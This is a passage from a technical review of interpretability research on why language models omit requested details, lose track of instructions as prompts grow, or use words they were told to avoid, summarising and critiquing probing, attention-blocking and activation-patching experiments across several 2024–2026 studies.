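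The shared condition also distorts the comparison between deployment and structure. The deployment group contains no cases in which the model favours a wrong value, while the structure group can contain many, because cases are assigned to it regardless of margin. Combining binding and deployment makes the comparison fairer, because both groups then include good and bad margins and differ mainly in whether the probe found the field active. For Qwen2.5 7B, supplying the field name repaired 189 of the 235 omissions with an active field, or 80%, compared with 48% of those with an inactive one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures are 36% and 12.5%. In this comparison, the gap is smaller for both models but remains, so the probe does seem to detect something relevant to the omission.

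These percentages are less precise than they would be if the cases were independent. A field missing from one query is often missing from the next, and the 230 structure cases for Qwen2.5 7B came from only 64 conversations. The 95% interval for their repair rate is 27% to 67%.

The result for structure cases also gives reason to be cautious about the label. In nearly half of them, Qwen2.5 7B produced the right value as soon as it had the field name, so it could still retrieve the requirement from the conversation. The probe found no sign that the field was active, but a linear probe may miss such a sign. The experiments also never changed the field signal. To show that a weak signal causes omissions, researchers would have to strengthen it in structure cases and check whether the model then starts the missing field without help.

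Llama 3.1 8B failed to write the right value in about half of its deployment cases, even with the field name in place. The margin is measured on a short standard text that contains only the domain and the missing field, but the repair continues the model's own query. Other fields in that query may have changed which value the model preferred. The model could also write something that was not on the list of candidates.

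Some of the omissions may not be failures. Dokme and Heck later tested a controller that corrects the queries. It searched the user's visible messages for the missing values and found none in 112 of the 198 binding cases. The prompt limited the model to what the user had said, so leaving those fields out may have been correct, unless the controller's rules failed to match an unusual wording.

### Outdated values keep competing

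In the hotel example, "north" remains in the conversation after the user changes it to "east". The activations at the old word can't reflect the later change. In a second collection of dialogues with 304 such changes, probes identified the old value at its original position 87–90% of the time and the new value at its own position 89–94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model has to determine which value applies when it writes the query.

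Probes at the decision position were poor at identifying which value was current. On controlled pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final cue, they were right 51–59% of the time, and small neural networks did no better. Yet Llama 3.1 70B chose the right value in both dialogues in 72% of pairs, while Qwen2.5 7B did so in only 3%. The larger model must have computed the answer in a place, or at a later point, that the probes did not cover.

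To test whether old values cause real errors, the researchers collected cases in which a model had written the old value instead of the current one. Qwen2.5 7B did this in 29 of 753 suitable cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 121 of 884. They then blocked each model's attention to the words where the user had stated the old value and let it write the query again.

| Words the model could not read | Qwen2.5 7B: errors repaired | Llama 3.1 8B: errors repaired |
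|---|---|---|
| The outdated value | 17 of 28 | 47 of 121 |
| An unrelated value | 3 of 28 | 9 of 121 |
| A random stretch of the same length | 3 of 28 | 8 of 121 |

One of the 29 Qwen cases had no unrelated value to block. Among queries the models already answered correctly, blocking the outdated value broke only 2 of 692 for Qwen2.5 7B and 9 of 702 for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas blocking the current value broke 90% and 84%.

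This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, because it does not share a condition with the diagnosis. If a model has resolved a conflict wrongly, removing the competitor should fix the error, and it did in 61% and 39% of cases. It is not a practical fix, since the researchers used the annotations to find the words to block. These errors also differ from the omissions above, because the field is present and only the value the user now wants is missing.

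### Wrong answers when the prompt names the field

Binding was the least common diagnosis for omitted fields, but in other tasks wrong values can be the main failure. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each. The prompt then asked for KEY1 and ended with "KEY1 = [", so the model had to supply only one word. A harder version gave the same key three values in turn and asked for the first.

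The correct word was always one of about 50 candidates. The researchers called a mistake a gating error if the model's most likely next token was not a candidate, and a binding error if it was the wrong candidate. They trained a probe on the last layer to identify the correct word and tested it on Qwen2.5-3B's binding errors, where guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Binding errors in which the probe found the correct word |
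|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First of three values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First of three values | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

When the model gave the wrong word, the probe could often still decode the correct one, so these errors were not simply losses of information. But the probe found the correct word in a smaller share of errors as the filler grew, and in three of the four conditions it missed the word in most errors. The paper's description, "present but not used", therefore fits many of the failures but not all.

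The probe also found little in the middle of the network. In the two-key task with 256 filler tokens, it identified the correct word in only 8.3% of errors at layer 18, compared with 73.9% at the last layer. The value seems to arrive late, as in the database queries, where probes could read it only once the field name was in place. Since the last layer feeds directly into the logits, the correct word may often have been the model's second choice. Counting how often this happened would show whether the probe adds anything to the output probabilities.

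The prompt ends with "KEY1 = [", which explains much of the contrast with Dokme and Heck. This ending has the same effect as supplying the missing field name, so the model can't fail to start the field. It can still give the wrong value or write something that is not a value.

The type of filler also affected which errors occurred. Karim and colleagues scattered the competing word through the filler to provoke binding errors. When the filler was a single repeated token, 99% of the errors in the two-key task at 512 tokens were gating errors instead. In another task, they set one key once and repeated a decoy word in the filler. With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B ranked the correct word above all other candidates 91% of the time but answered correctly only 24% of the time, because its top-ranked token was usually not a candidate. Binding therefore causes most such errors only with particular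 prompts.

The researchers also used activation patching to locate the problem. They copied activations from prompts with random filler, which the models handled, into prompts with the competing word in the filler. Copying the output of one late attention layer recovered up to 18%, 23% and 36% of the lost margin in a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model. Copying the last feed-forward layer's output recovered −20%, +7% and −19%. The evidence that late attention layers matter is more convincing than the evidence for the paper's conclusion that late feed-forward layers corrupt the correct answer. Where recovery was negative, the output from the successful run favoured the correct word less than the output it replaced, so the change in that layer can't have caused the failure.

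With 1,024 filler tokens, restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This does not identify the cause, because a restatement would help both a model that had lost the value and one that still carried it but favoured a competing value. The researchers describe a control that restates something irrelevant in the same format, but they report results only for correct restatements.

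### How much carries over to free text?

The diagnosis of omitted fields relies on a known list of fields, a short set of possible values and an exact piece of text that prompts for each value. A résumé or a summary has none of these. The probes also learned from about 22,000 annotated decisions, and a résumé comes with no annotations of when a requirement is active.

Even for queries, the proportions may not hold with real users, because the simulated user spoke in fixed templates. Dokme and Heck also ran five models on 4,490 turns of human-written dialogue, without sorting the omissions by cause. The models failed to give the right value for about 46% of the required fields. In 21% of cases, the researchers' matching rules found no point where the user stated the value. For example, a user might say "book it" after the system suggests a hotel, so that only the system has mentioned the hotel's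 name. An answer key that requires the name then conflicts with an instruction to use only what the user said.

An older study, *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2024), comes closer to free text. It examined BART and T5, transformers in which an encoder reads the whole input before a separate decoder starts writing. The models had to turn a short list of facts into sentences. For example, given facts about Nurhan Atasoy that mentioned both Istanbul and Turkey, BART wrote about Istanbul and left out Turkey.

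Probes on the encoder's output could detect most of the entities that the text would omit or distort. The researchers suggest that the encoder gives these entities a weaker signal, which resembles a structure failure. They also had BART choose its words in four ways and compared which entities went missing. In hand-checked texts, the average overlap was between 0.53 and 0.63, where 1 means identical omissions. Much of the problem therefore seems to exist before the model starts writing, though how it picks words also affects which entities go missing. Without an intervention, these results don't show whether the weak signal causes the omissions.

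Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, looked for omitted content in newer models as they wrote. The models summarised English news articles in other languages. At every layer, the researchers used the logit lens to track the probabilities of omitted and hallucinated entities, most of which were numbers, units and dates. An entity counted as omitted if it appeared in the reference summary but not in the model's, and as hallucinated if it appeared in the model's summary but in neither the article nor the reference summary.

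Hallucinated entities became likely in the later layers, at about the same depth as the words of the target language. The probability of omitted entities stayed near zero in most layers, which could mean that the models never came close to mentioning them. This result does not support the idea that late layers suppress entities that earlier layers made likely.

But the contrast is partly built into the definitions. A hallucinated entity is one the model wrote, so it must have been likely at the end, while an omitted one was never chosen. The score also averages over every step of the summary. If an entity had a 40% chance of appearing at one step of a 100-token summary and no chance elsewhere, its average would be 0.004, which looks like zero. The logit lens can also miss a requirement that does not yet affect the next word. Nobody told the models to include these entities, so the omissions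 are differences from a reference summary, not failures to follow instructions.

A method closer to blocking the source is to change a fact in the input and see whether the output depends on it. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) did this with 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair included a certain fact and the other left it out. They replaced the fact in the source, for example by changing "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measured how much this lowered the probability a model assigned to each unchanged summary. The drop should be larger for the summary that contains the fact.

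The change, averaged over up to three replacements, separated complete summaries from incomplete ones with an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825 across four models. Replacing facts that belonged to other examples gave 0.533 to 0.553, so the effect depends on replacing the right part of the source. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also made the summaries less likely. Subtracting that effect from the single-replacement version lowered AUROC from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624, so much of the signal comes from shared wording. The method can help detect an omission, but it can't explain why a model makes one, because the researchers created the omissions by editing reference summaries.

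The idea that models retrieve specific details from where they first appeared is thus plausible for free text, but the proportions of structure, binding and deployment failures may not be the same. Agarwal's recipe experiment is another reason to be cautious about the field probes. Its best probe was only slightly more accurate than a guess from the ingredients' names, and a linear probe at the last layer was 9 points less accurate than that guess.

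For the résumé, the closest equivalent to supplying a field name would be adding a heading such as "Infrastructure tools:" to the draft and letting the model continue. If the model then wrote "Terraform", the original omission would resemble a deployment failure. But the heading alone suggests Terraform, so researchers would also have to test it on requests that never mention Terraform.

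## Do models lose track of instructions as texts grow longer or instructions multiply?

The queries in Dokme and Heck's study were a line long. In a longer answer, an instruction may have to take effect hundreds of tokens after the model has read it, while the model is working on something else. Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for the human version, remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home.

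### Adding another task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) borrowed this idea to test OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The test used 90 prompts from IFEval, six for each of 15 types of instruction. Each prompt contains a writing task and a rule for the response, such as using only capital letters. Mittal added an unrelated task to the end of the prompt, then used code to check whether the whole response still followed the rule.

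| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One trivia question | 82.2% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Summary of a news article | 77.5% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

Every added task lowered compliance, by 1 to 20 percentage points. The drops were largest with five arithmetic problems, but those estimates are also the least certain, with 95% intervals about 25 points wide. More work did not always lead to more failures, since DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the rule more often with three arithmetic problems (84.4%) than with one.

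Compliance fell much more for some types of instruction than for others. Adding one arithmetic problem reduced compliance with an instruction to end on an exact phrase by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 for the other two models. Compliance with bans on particular words did not fall, and compliance with bans on commas fell only for DeepSeek-V3.1, by 11 points. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every token, whereas an ending is due only once, long after the model has read the instruction.

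The evidence for this explanation is weak. With six prompts per type, a 17-point drop is about one prompt. The paper also counts JSON formatting and bullet lists as instructions due at the end, although they apply to the whole response. Postscripts do come at the end, but when Mittal later combined several instructions, two of the three models included them at least 98% of the time. The models may have avoided the banned words simply because arithmetic answers rarely call for them, whereas some other contexts would strongly suggest them.

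Many of the failures also look more like a different reading of the prompt than like forgetting. In one case, the user asked for a rap song that ends with "Peace!" and has no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The checker recorded a failure because the whole response did not end with "Peace!", but the user had asked only for the song to end that way.

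Mittal read all 187 failures in which the model completed the added task correctly and had followed the rule when that task was absent. Mittal classified 169 of them as following the rule in part of the response, so in those cases the model had evidently not lost the instruction when it started writing. It may have lost the instruction by the time it reached the added task, or it may have treated the rule as applying only to the original task. The second explanation is less likely for a few prompts whose wording applies the rule to the whole response. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 was told to use no commas "in your response", and it avoided them while rewriting a sentence but then used two in the arithmetic.

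Mittal also tried a more prominent format, which put the rule at the top under the label "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100% in every condition. But this format also left out the original writing task, so the model had only one thing to do. A cleaner comparison used prompts with one to five instructions that differed only in whether they ended with a reminder. The reminder raised the share of responses that followed every instruction by 2 to 6 percentage points. Much of the recovery with the prominent format probably came from removing the writing task.

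### Adding more instructions

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on 4,527 prompts, each containing one to 12 instructions. The instructions were of 36 types that code could check, such as writing an exact number of sentences or avoiding a certain letter.

Like IFEval, the study reports both instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy. With eight instructions, the models followed 41% of the instructions on average but followed all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. Prompt-level accuracy fell below 50% at seven instructions for GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

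Some of this decline is expected because each added instruction is another chance to fail. If failures are independent, a model that follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time will follow all ten about 60% of the time. GPT-5.5's results fell faster than independent failures would explain. It followed a single instruction 98.4% of the time, so it should have followed all seven instructions 89% of the time, but it did so less than 50% of the time.

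The extra decline occurred because models followed each instruction less often as the number of instructions grew. GPT-5.5 followed an individual instruction 83.8% of the time when given seven and 68.2% when given ten. With six instructions, the rate was 85.8%. If failures were independent, GPT-5.5 would have followed all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least half the time, so dependence between failures did not add to the decline. Across all 15 models, the average rate per instruction with k instructions was close to 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), so each added instruction lowered the rate by about 8% of its previous value.

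Vasileva also finds that models follow all their instructions more often than expected if success on each instruction were independent of the others. But the reported advantage is 26 points even for a single instruction, where the observed and predicted rates should be identical. The prediction therefore seems to use success rates averaged across prompts with different numbers of instructions, which makes the size of the advantage unreliable.

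Vasileva argues that the rate at which models follow each instruction falls because failures accumulate, and that instructions do not interfere with one another. The evidence is that failures on different instructions were almost uncorrelated, but this can't rule out interference. For example, a limit on word length might make an exact sentence count harder to achieve in every response without making the two failures correlated. A better test would compare how often models get the sentence count right with and without the word-length limit.

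Instructions seem likely to interfere with one another, because each new one leaves fewer acceptable texts. A program that checked for contradictions rejected about 98% of random sets of 12 instructions. Even when a set passed, a model could represent all 12 instructions and still fail to find a text that satisfies them.

The instructions also differed greatly in how well they survived. The table shows average compliance across the models.

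| Instruction | Alone | Average over 1 to 12 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Do not use digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Make the first letters of the sentences spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

As in Mittal's test, models reliably obeyed bans on words. They were also fairly good at including required words, so the missing keywords in the résumé are not the main kind of failure caused by giving a model many instructions.

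The code also gave partial credit, so a response with 48 words scored about 0.96 if the target was 50. For the instruction never to repeat a word, responses earned 78.6% of the possible credit but passed only 28.4% of the time. Vasileva interprets such gaps as a sign that models understand an instruction but can't keep following it throughout the text. That is plausible for word counts, but a model that ignored the rule against repeating words could also earn much of the credit, because many words in a short text are unique anyway.

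Vasileva had three models write five responses to each prompt and counted a success if any response followed every instruction. The largest gain from the extra attempts was 22 to 24 points, but it would have been 51 to 54 if the attempts had been independent. The models tended to fail on the same prompts each time, which suggests that difficult combinations of instructions mattered more than chance lapses.

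### How a growing text dilutes the prompt

The best-known internal explanation for forgotten instructions is attention decay. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that models drift from a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) within a few rounds of dialogue, and attributed this to declining attention to the prompt.

Some decline is to be expected because an attention head's weights always add up to 1. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a prompt of P tokens followed by t other tokens receives P / (P + t) of that attention. A 30-token instruction would get half of the attention after 30 more tokens, a tenth after 270 and a hundredth after 2,970.

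Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, examined how this dilution affects a model's activations. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the activations at the same point in that text. Since the text was identical, any difference between the activations must have come from the prompts.

The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α). In the last layer of Pythia-160m, a small model, training made the difference fade faster, raising α from 0.36 to 0.66. When the text grew ten times longer, about 44% of the difference remained in the untrained model and 22% in the trained one. The difference faded at almost the same rate whether the two prompts were unrelated sentences or differed in only one word.

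Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference. For prompts of at most P tokens and a model with L layers,

difference ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model but not on P or t. The logarithm grows so slowly that the whole expression eventually approaches zero.

The proof starts from the softmax function. If all attention scores lie between −B and B, one token contributes at most e^B to the total, and all n visible tokens together contribute at least n × e^(−B). So no token can receive more than e^(2B) / n of the attention, and a prompt of P tokens can receive at most P times that. The prompt can also influence later tokens indirectly, when one token attends to the prompt and another attends to that token. Xiang calls this relay and shows that each further layer adds at most one logarithmic factor.

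The theorem holds only if attention scores stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes, which the design of the models in question ensures. The activations must also not come too close to zero before the model rescales them, because rescaling would then magnify small differences. Xiang checked this second condition on texts of up to 1,024 tokens but did not prove it in general. The theorem does not cover models that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, or models that raise attention scores as the text grows.

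Even where the theorem applies, it puts almost no limit on attention in texts of realistic length. The limit depends on the gap between a head's highest and lowest attention scores, because a large gap lets the head concentrate on a few tokens. In layers 1 to 3 of the trained Pythia-160m, the typical gap was 17 to 18. Since e^17 is about 24 million, a 30-token prompt could keep all of the attention until the text passed 700 million tokens without exceeding the limit. As Xiang acknowledges, the theorem does not predict the fading measured in trained models.

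A model may also retain an instruction whose trace has faded. Dokme and Heck's probes mostly failed to find a requested value just before the answer, yet the models could often retrieve it once they had the field name. Xiang's later texts were unrelated to the prompts, so the models needed little information from the prompts to process them. The decay measurements also used models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

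The theorem is "conditional" because it treats the later text as fixed. In ordinary use, the prompt shapes that text, which can then carry the instruction forward. For example, each French word a model writes makes the next one more likely to be French. In a small test, after 512 tokens, a classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the generated text alone, with 81% accuracy for one model and 84% for another.

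The text before the final line contains no such evidence of an instruction about that line, which might help explain why some endings fail. By the same reasoning, models should also struggle to avoid forbidden words, since a word's absence is just as hard to notice, but those bans were among the most robust instructions.

### What happens when researchers restore attention to the prompt?

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a bias to the attention scores that later tokens give to prompt tokens:

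new score = old score + s × ln(n / P)

Here n is the number of tokens so far and s sets the strength. If attention is otherwise even, setting s = 1 multiplies the weight of each prompt token by n / P before the softmax function rescales the weights. This offsets the decline as n grows.

In the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160m, boosting attention to the prompt at full strength lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25 and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. At half strength, α fell to 0.48 and perplexity rose by 2.6%. As a control, Xiang applied an equally strong boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt. At full strength this lowered α only to 0.53, so most of the effect depended on attending to the prompt itself.

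The correction also improved adherence. When Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens, applying the correction at half strength raised the share of responses entirely in French from 31% to 94%. However, in the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the correction had the side effect of raising the share of responses whose second half discussed the instruction itself from 19% to between 56% and 69%. This was partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

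In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text and had the same average size. If growing length were the main reason for the failures, the growing boost should have worked better. Results were also similar over eight-turn conversations: 78% stayed in French throughout without a boost, 84% or 91% with the growing boost, and 84% or 88% with the constant one. With only 32 conversations per condition, the test could have missed a modest difference. Still, the results support the simpler conclusion that these small models attend too little to the instruction in general.

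Measuring attention to the prompt does not reliably detect the problem. Xiang found that attention weights predicted the rate of fading only briefly during training. Before that, the weights did not capture relay, which carried 73% to 97% of the late difference beyond the first layer of the untrained network. Later, much of the weight went to attention sinks, such as the first token, which carry no information specific to the prompt.

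### Can "fatigue" signals detect the problem?

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, nevertheless gave attention to the prompt the largest weight in an index meant to show when a long response is going wrong:

index = 0.40 × loss of attention to the prompt + 0.35 × abnormal entropy + 0.25 × drift

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and drift is the distance between the current activation and the activation at the last prompt token. The index is the sum of these two signals, each first scaled to between 0 and 1. In nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the index predicted declining task performance with an AUROC of 0.95, and its correlation with repetition was 0.94.

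Such an index could help detect when a response is deteriorating, but the correlations do not explain why. Attention to the prompt tends to fall as any text grows, and the researchers note that drift rises slowly even in stable responses. Repetition also makes the next token easy to predict, so low entropy may result from it. To justify its complexity, the index should outperform a simple token count combined with a check for repeated phrases.

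The three signals may not reflect a single underlying state either. Storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision made entropy fall further and vary more, but left attention and drift largely unchanged. Marwah and colleagues describe the axioms behind their index as design requirements, not a mechanistic theory of why models degrade.

### Does it help to reason before answering?

Reasoning could make a model better or worse at following instructions. It puts more text between the instruction and the answer, but it also lets the model restate the instruction just before answering. In Karim and colleagues' experiment, restating a value every 128 tokens led to almost perfect answers.

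Models are poor at following instructions about their own reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 questions, each with one of six types of instruction, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The instruction applied to the reasoning in one version and to the final response in the other. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in their reasoning and 57.3% of the time in their responses.

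The gap varied with the instruction. No model ever followed an instruction to reason in capital letters or in JSON, but DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language. The researchers set each word limit so that a model that ignored it would still meet it about 20% of the time, so some of the successes may be accidental.

In one failure, the user asked DeepSeek-R1 to add 10 and 5 and to reason in fewer than five words. The model began by noting the word limit and exceeded it in doing so, so it failed to follow an instruction it had represented. Kwon and colleagues also found less adherence on harder sets of questions. Harder questions usually take longer to reason through, which gives a model more chances to break a rule such as the ban on commas.

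These results concern control over the reasoning, and a model could break every rule about its reasoning and still follow its instructions in the response. Some evidence on the response itself is not encouraging. Although o4-mini reasons before it answers, it lost an average of 8.9 points in Mittal's test when the prompt included another task, compared with 10.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6.0 for Llama 3.3 70B.

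Vasileva asked three models to write a plan before responding and compared the results with prompts of the same length that did not ask for one. Each added instruction lowered the rate at which models followed individual instructions by 4.8% when the prompt asked for a plan and 5.2% when it didn't. Asking for a plan lowered the number of instructions at which GPT-5.5 failed most prompts from eight to seven. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a plan only 56% of the time, but the other two models always did, so ignored requests don't fully explain the lack of improvement. Neither comparison switches reasoning on and off in the same model, so the longer reasoning that models learn in training might still help.

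Reasoning can also use up the tokens a model needs for its answer. With a larger output limit and no request to plan, DeepSeek V4 Pro began to fail most prompts at five instructions instead of three. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth to second place among the 15 models when its limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Some failures under the smaller limit were therefore probably answers the model had no room to finish.

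## Why does a model use a word it was told to avoid?

Forgetting is an unlikely cause when the instruction, question and answer all fit in a few lines. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested word bans under these conditions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to answer 2,500 questions in exactly one English word, and each prompt banned the most natural answer. For example, the model might have to name the capital of France without using "Paris".

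The questions covered facts, common sense, idioms with a missing word and surreal scenes. To check that each forbidden word was the natural answer, Rana had another language model answer the question without seeing that word, and kept the question only if its answer matched the forbidden word.

### How much does a ban change?

Rana compared each prompt with a version that lacked the ban, using three quantities:

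- **P0** is the probability that the answer's first word is the forbidden word when the prompt contains no ban.
- **P1** is the same probability when the prompt contains the ban.
- **Suppression** is P0 − P1.

Both probabilities include different spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", but exclude longer words such as "Parisian". If P0 is 0.95 and P1 is 0.20, suppression is 0.75. Negative suppression means the ban made the word more likely.

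The model then answered each question 16 times with the ban in place, giving 40,000 answers. Rana fitted this curve to the results:

probability of a violation = sigmoid(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0)

At P0 = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the curve predicts violations in 6% of answers. At P0 = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the prediction is 39%.

| P0 | Questions | Answers that used the word | Curve at the middle of the range |
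|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% | 39% |

If the ban had no effect, the model would use the word at a rate of about P0. In the bottom row, the ban therefore prevented about half of the violations. The curve describes averages well but is much less informative about single questions, since many questions with a high P0 rarely led to a violation.

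### Successes and failures at the same P0

For the rest of the analysis, Rana counted a question as a failure if the model's answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, contained the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes. Failures were concentrated among questions with a high P0, so Rana compared failures with successes within each P0 range.

| P0 | Average suppression in successes | Average suppression in failures |
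|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 0.90 (465 questions) | 0.19 (438 questions) |
| Below 0.2 | 0.02 (942 questions) | −0.41 (62 questions) |

Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, as Rana acknowledges. Suppose P0 is 0.95 for every question, P1 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a question counts as a failure when P1 is above 0.5. Failures would then have an average P1 of 0.75 and an average suppression of 0.20, compared with 0.25 and 0.70 for successes. The ban would seem much weaker in failures even though only chance separated the groups.

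The real figure for failures, 0.19, is almost the same as in this example. The real figure for successes is 0.90, compared with 0.70 in the example, so a ban that worked usually removed the word almost completely.

The negative value in the lower row mostly follows from the definition, although Rana argues that it does not. If a word has a probability below 0.2 without the ban, it usually has to become more likely before it can be the model's top answer. Averaged over all 1,004 questions in that range, suppression was about −0.01, so the ban had almost no net effect.

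The increase in those 62 cases is still real, because the two prompts differed only in the ban. This effect, in which mentioning a word makes a model more likely to produce it, is called priming. The ban may also have revealed the answer, since another model had judged each forbidden word to be the best answer, but Qwen rarely produced these words until the prompt mentioned them. A control prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it would help show how much of the increase comes from the mention alone.

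### The last layers

Rana used the logit lens to follow the forbidden word through the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The word's probability stayed close to zero through layer 21 in every condition. Successes and failures diverged in layers 22 to 27, but only when the prompt contained the ban. For questions with P0 of at least 0.8, the final probability of the word's first token fell from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes and from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures.

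Direct logit attribution showed which components contributed to this difference. With the ban in place, the feed-forward part of layer 27 added 12.4 to the word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. The attention part subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, the two groups were nearly identical.

The feed-forward difference is larger, but it doesn't show that this component causes the failures. Only differences between logits affect the output, and Rana reports contributions to the forbidden word but not to its competitors. The last feed-forward layer may also respond to a word that already has the highest logit, in which case its larger contribution would result from earlier computations.

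Rana therefore used activation patching on 125 successes and 125 failures, copying the activation at the decision position from the run without the ban into the run with the ban, one layer at a time.

| Layers patched | Successes: change in the word's probability (percentage points) | Failures: change in the word's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 1 either way | Less than 1 either way |
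| 18–19 | +1 to +3 | −1 to 0 |
| 20–23 | +1 to +6 | −14 to −5 |
| 24–25 | +2 to +7 | −15 to −14 |
| 26–27 | +24 to +38 | −14 to −11 |

Removing the ban's influence from the late layers made the banned word more likely in cases where the model had obeyed the ban and less likely in cases where it had broken it. Rana takes this as causal evidence that these layers carry the difference between compliance and violation.

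The result for layer 27 adds little, however, because only the final scoring step follows that layer. The patch therefore reproduces the output of the run without the ban. The change in probability must equal the word's probability without the ban minus its probability with it, a difference Rana had already measured.

The negative signs for failures also depend on which questions Rana chose, so the opposite effects in the two groups are not a general rule. The patching sample included similar numbers of questions from each range of P0, so only about a fifth of its failures had a P0 of at least 0.8, compared with 70% of all failures. In those high-P0 failures, the ban made the word slightly less likely on average, so the same patch at layer 27 would make it more likely.

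When the model avoided the word, patching layer 24 or 25 changed little, probably because the last two layers could still read the ban from earlier positions and suppress the word again. Most of the suppression therefore seems to enter in layers 26 and 27. In the failures Rana patched, the ban had already boosted the word at the decision position by layers 20 to 24.

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) found a similar boost in other small models. The researchers calculated steering vectors from prompts that told a model not to use a certain word. Adding such a vector made the word more likely, so the vector evidently represented the word more strongly than the prohibition. To make a word less likely, they had to subtract a vector calculated from requests to include it.

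### Patterns that are just as common in successes

The model may fail when it attends more to "Paris" than to "Do not". Rana found this pattern in 90% of failures, but it also appears in successes, which weakens the support for this explanation.

| Pattern | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| The ban made the word more likely | 27.2% | 12.8% |
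| The ban lowered its probability by more than 0.1 | 39.9% | 54.1% |

The model failed on 25% of all questions and on 24% of those with the attention pattern, so the pattern doesn't explain the failures and wouldn't help predict them. An earlier version of Rana's paper classified failures without reporting base rates for successes. The revised version adds them, corrects several technical errors and uses results from rerun experiments.

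Attending to a forbidden word may help a model avoid it. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave Llama 2 questions with one-word answers and forbade the correct answer. This reduced the odds of that answer more than 1,000-fold on average. Of the model's 1,057 components, 35 were enough to reproduce the full effect, including 28 attention heads. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 20% of their attention on average, compared with less than 1% for the other heads, and tended to lower the score of whatever word they attended to.

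These heads could also suppress the wrong word. When the prompt forbade only the irrelevant word "floor", the model correctly answered "California" to a question about the Golden Gate Bridge with a probability of 96%. Wang and colleagues then described the model in the prompt as an assistant "from California", and the probability fell to 18%.

A probe can detect a forbidden concept even when the model obeys the ban, so detection alone isn't evidence of failure. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe scenes without mentioning a related concept, such as an Arctic landscape without a white bear. The model never used the forbidden words, but the concept was much easier to decode from its activations than when the prompt didn't mention it. It was harder to decode than when the prompt asked for it. Some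 of this signal comes from the word appearing in the prompt, but the concept was also easier to decode when the ban described it without naming it.

The second pattern in the table is more useful. When the ban made the word more likely, the model failed 41% of the time, compared with 25% overall. Part of this difference again follows from the definition, because a failure requires a high P1, and a high P1 is more likely to exceed P0. The measure also treats an increase of 0.001 the same as one of 0.5. Rana recommends comparing P1 with P0 to predict violations, but P1 alone should work better, since it is nearly the probability of a violation.

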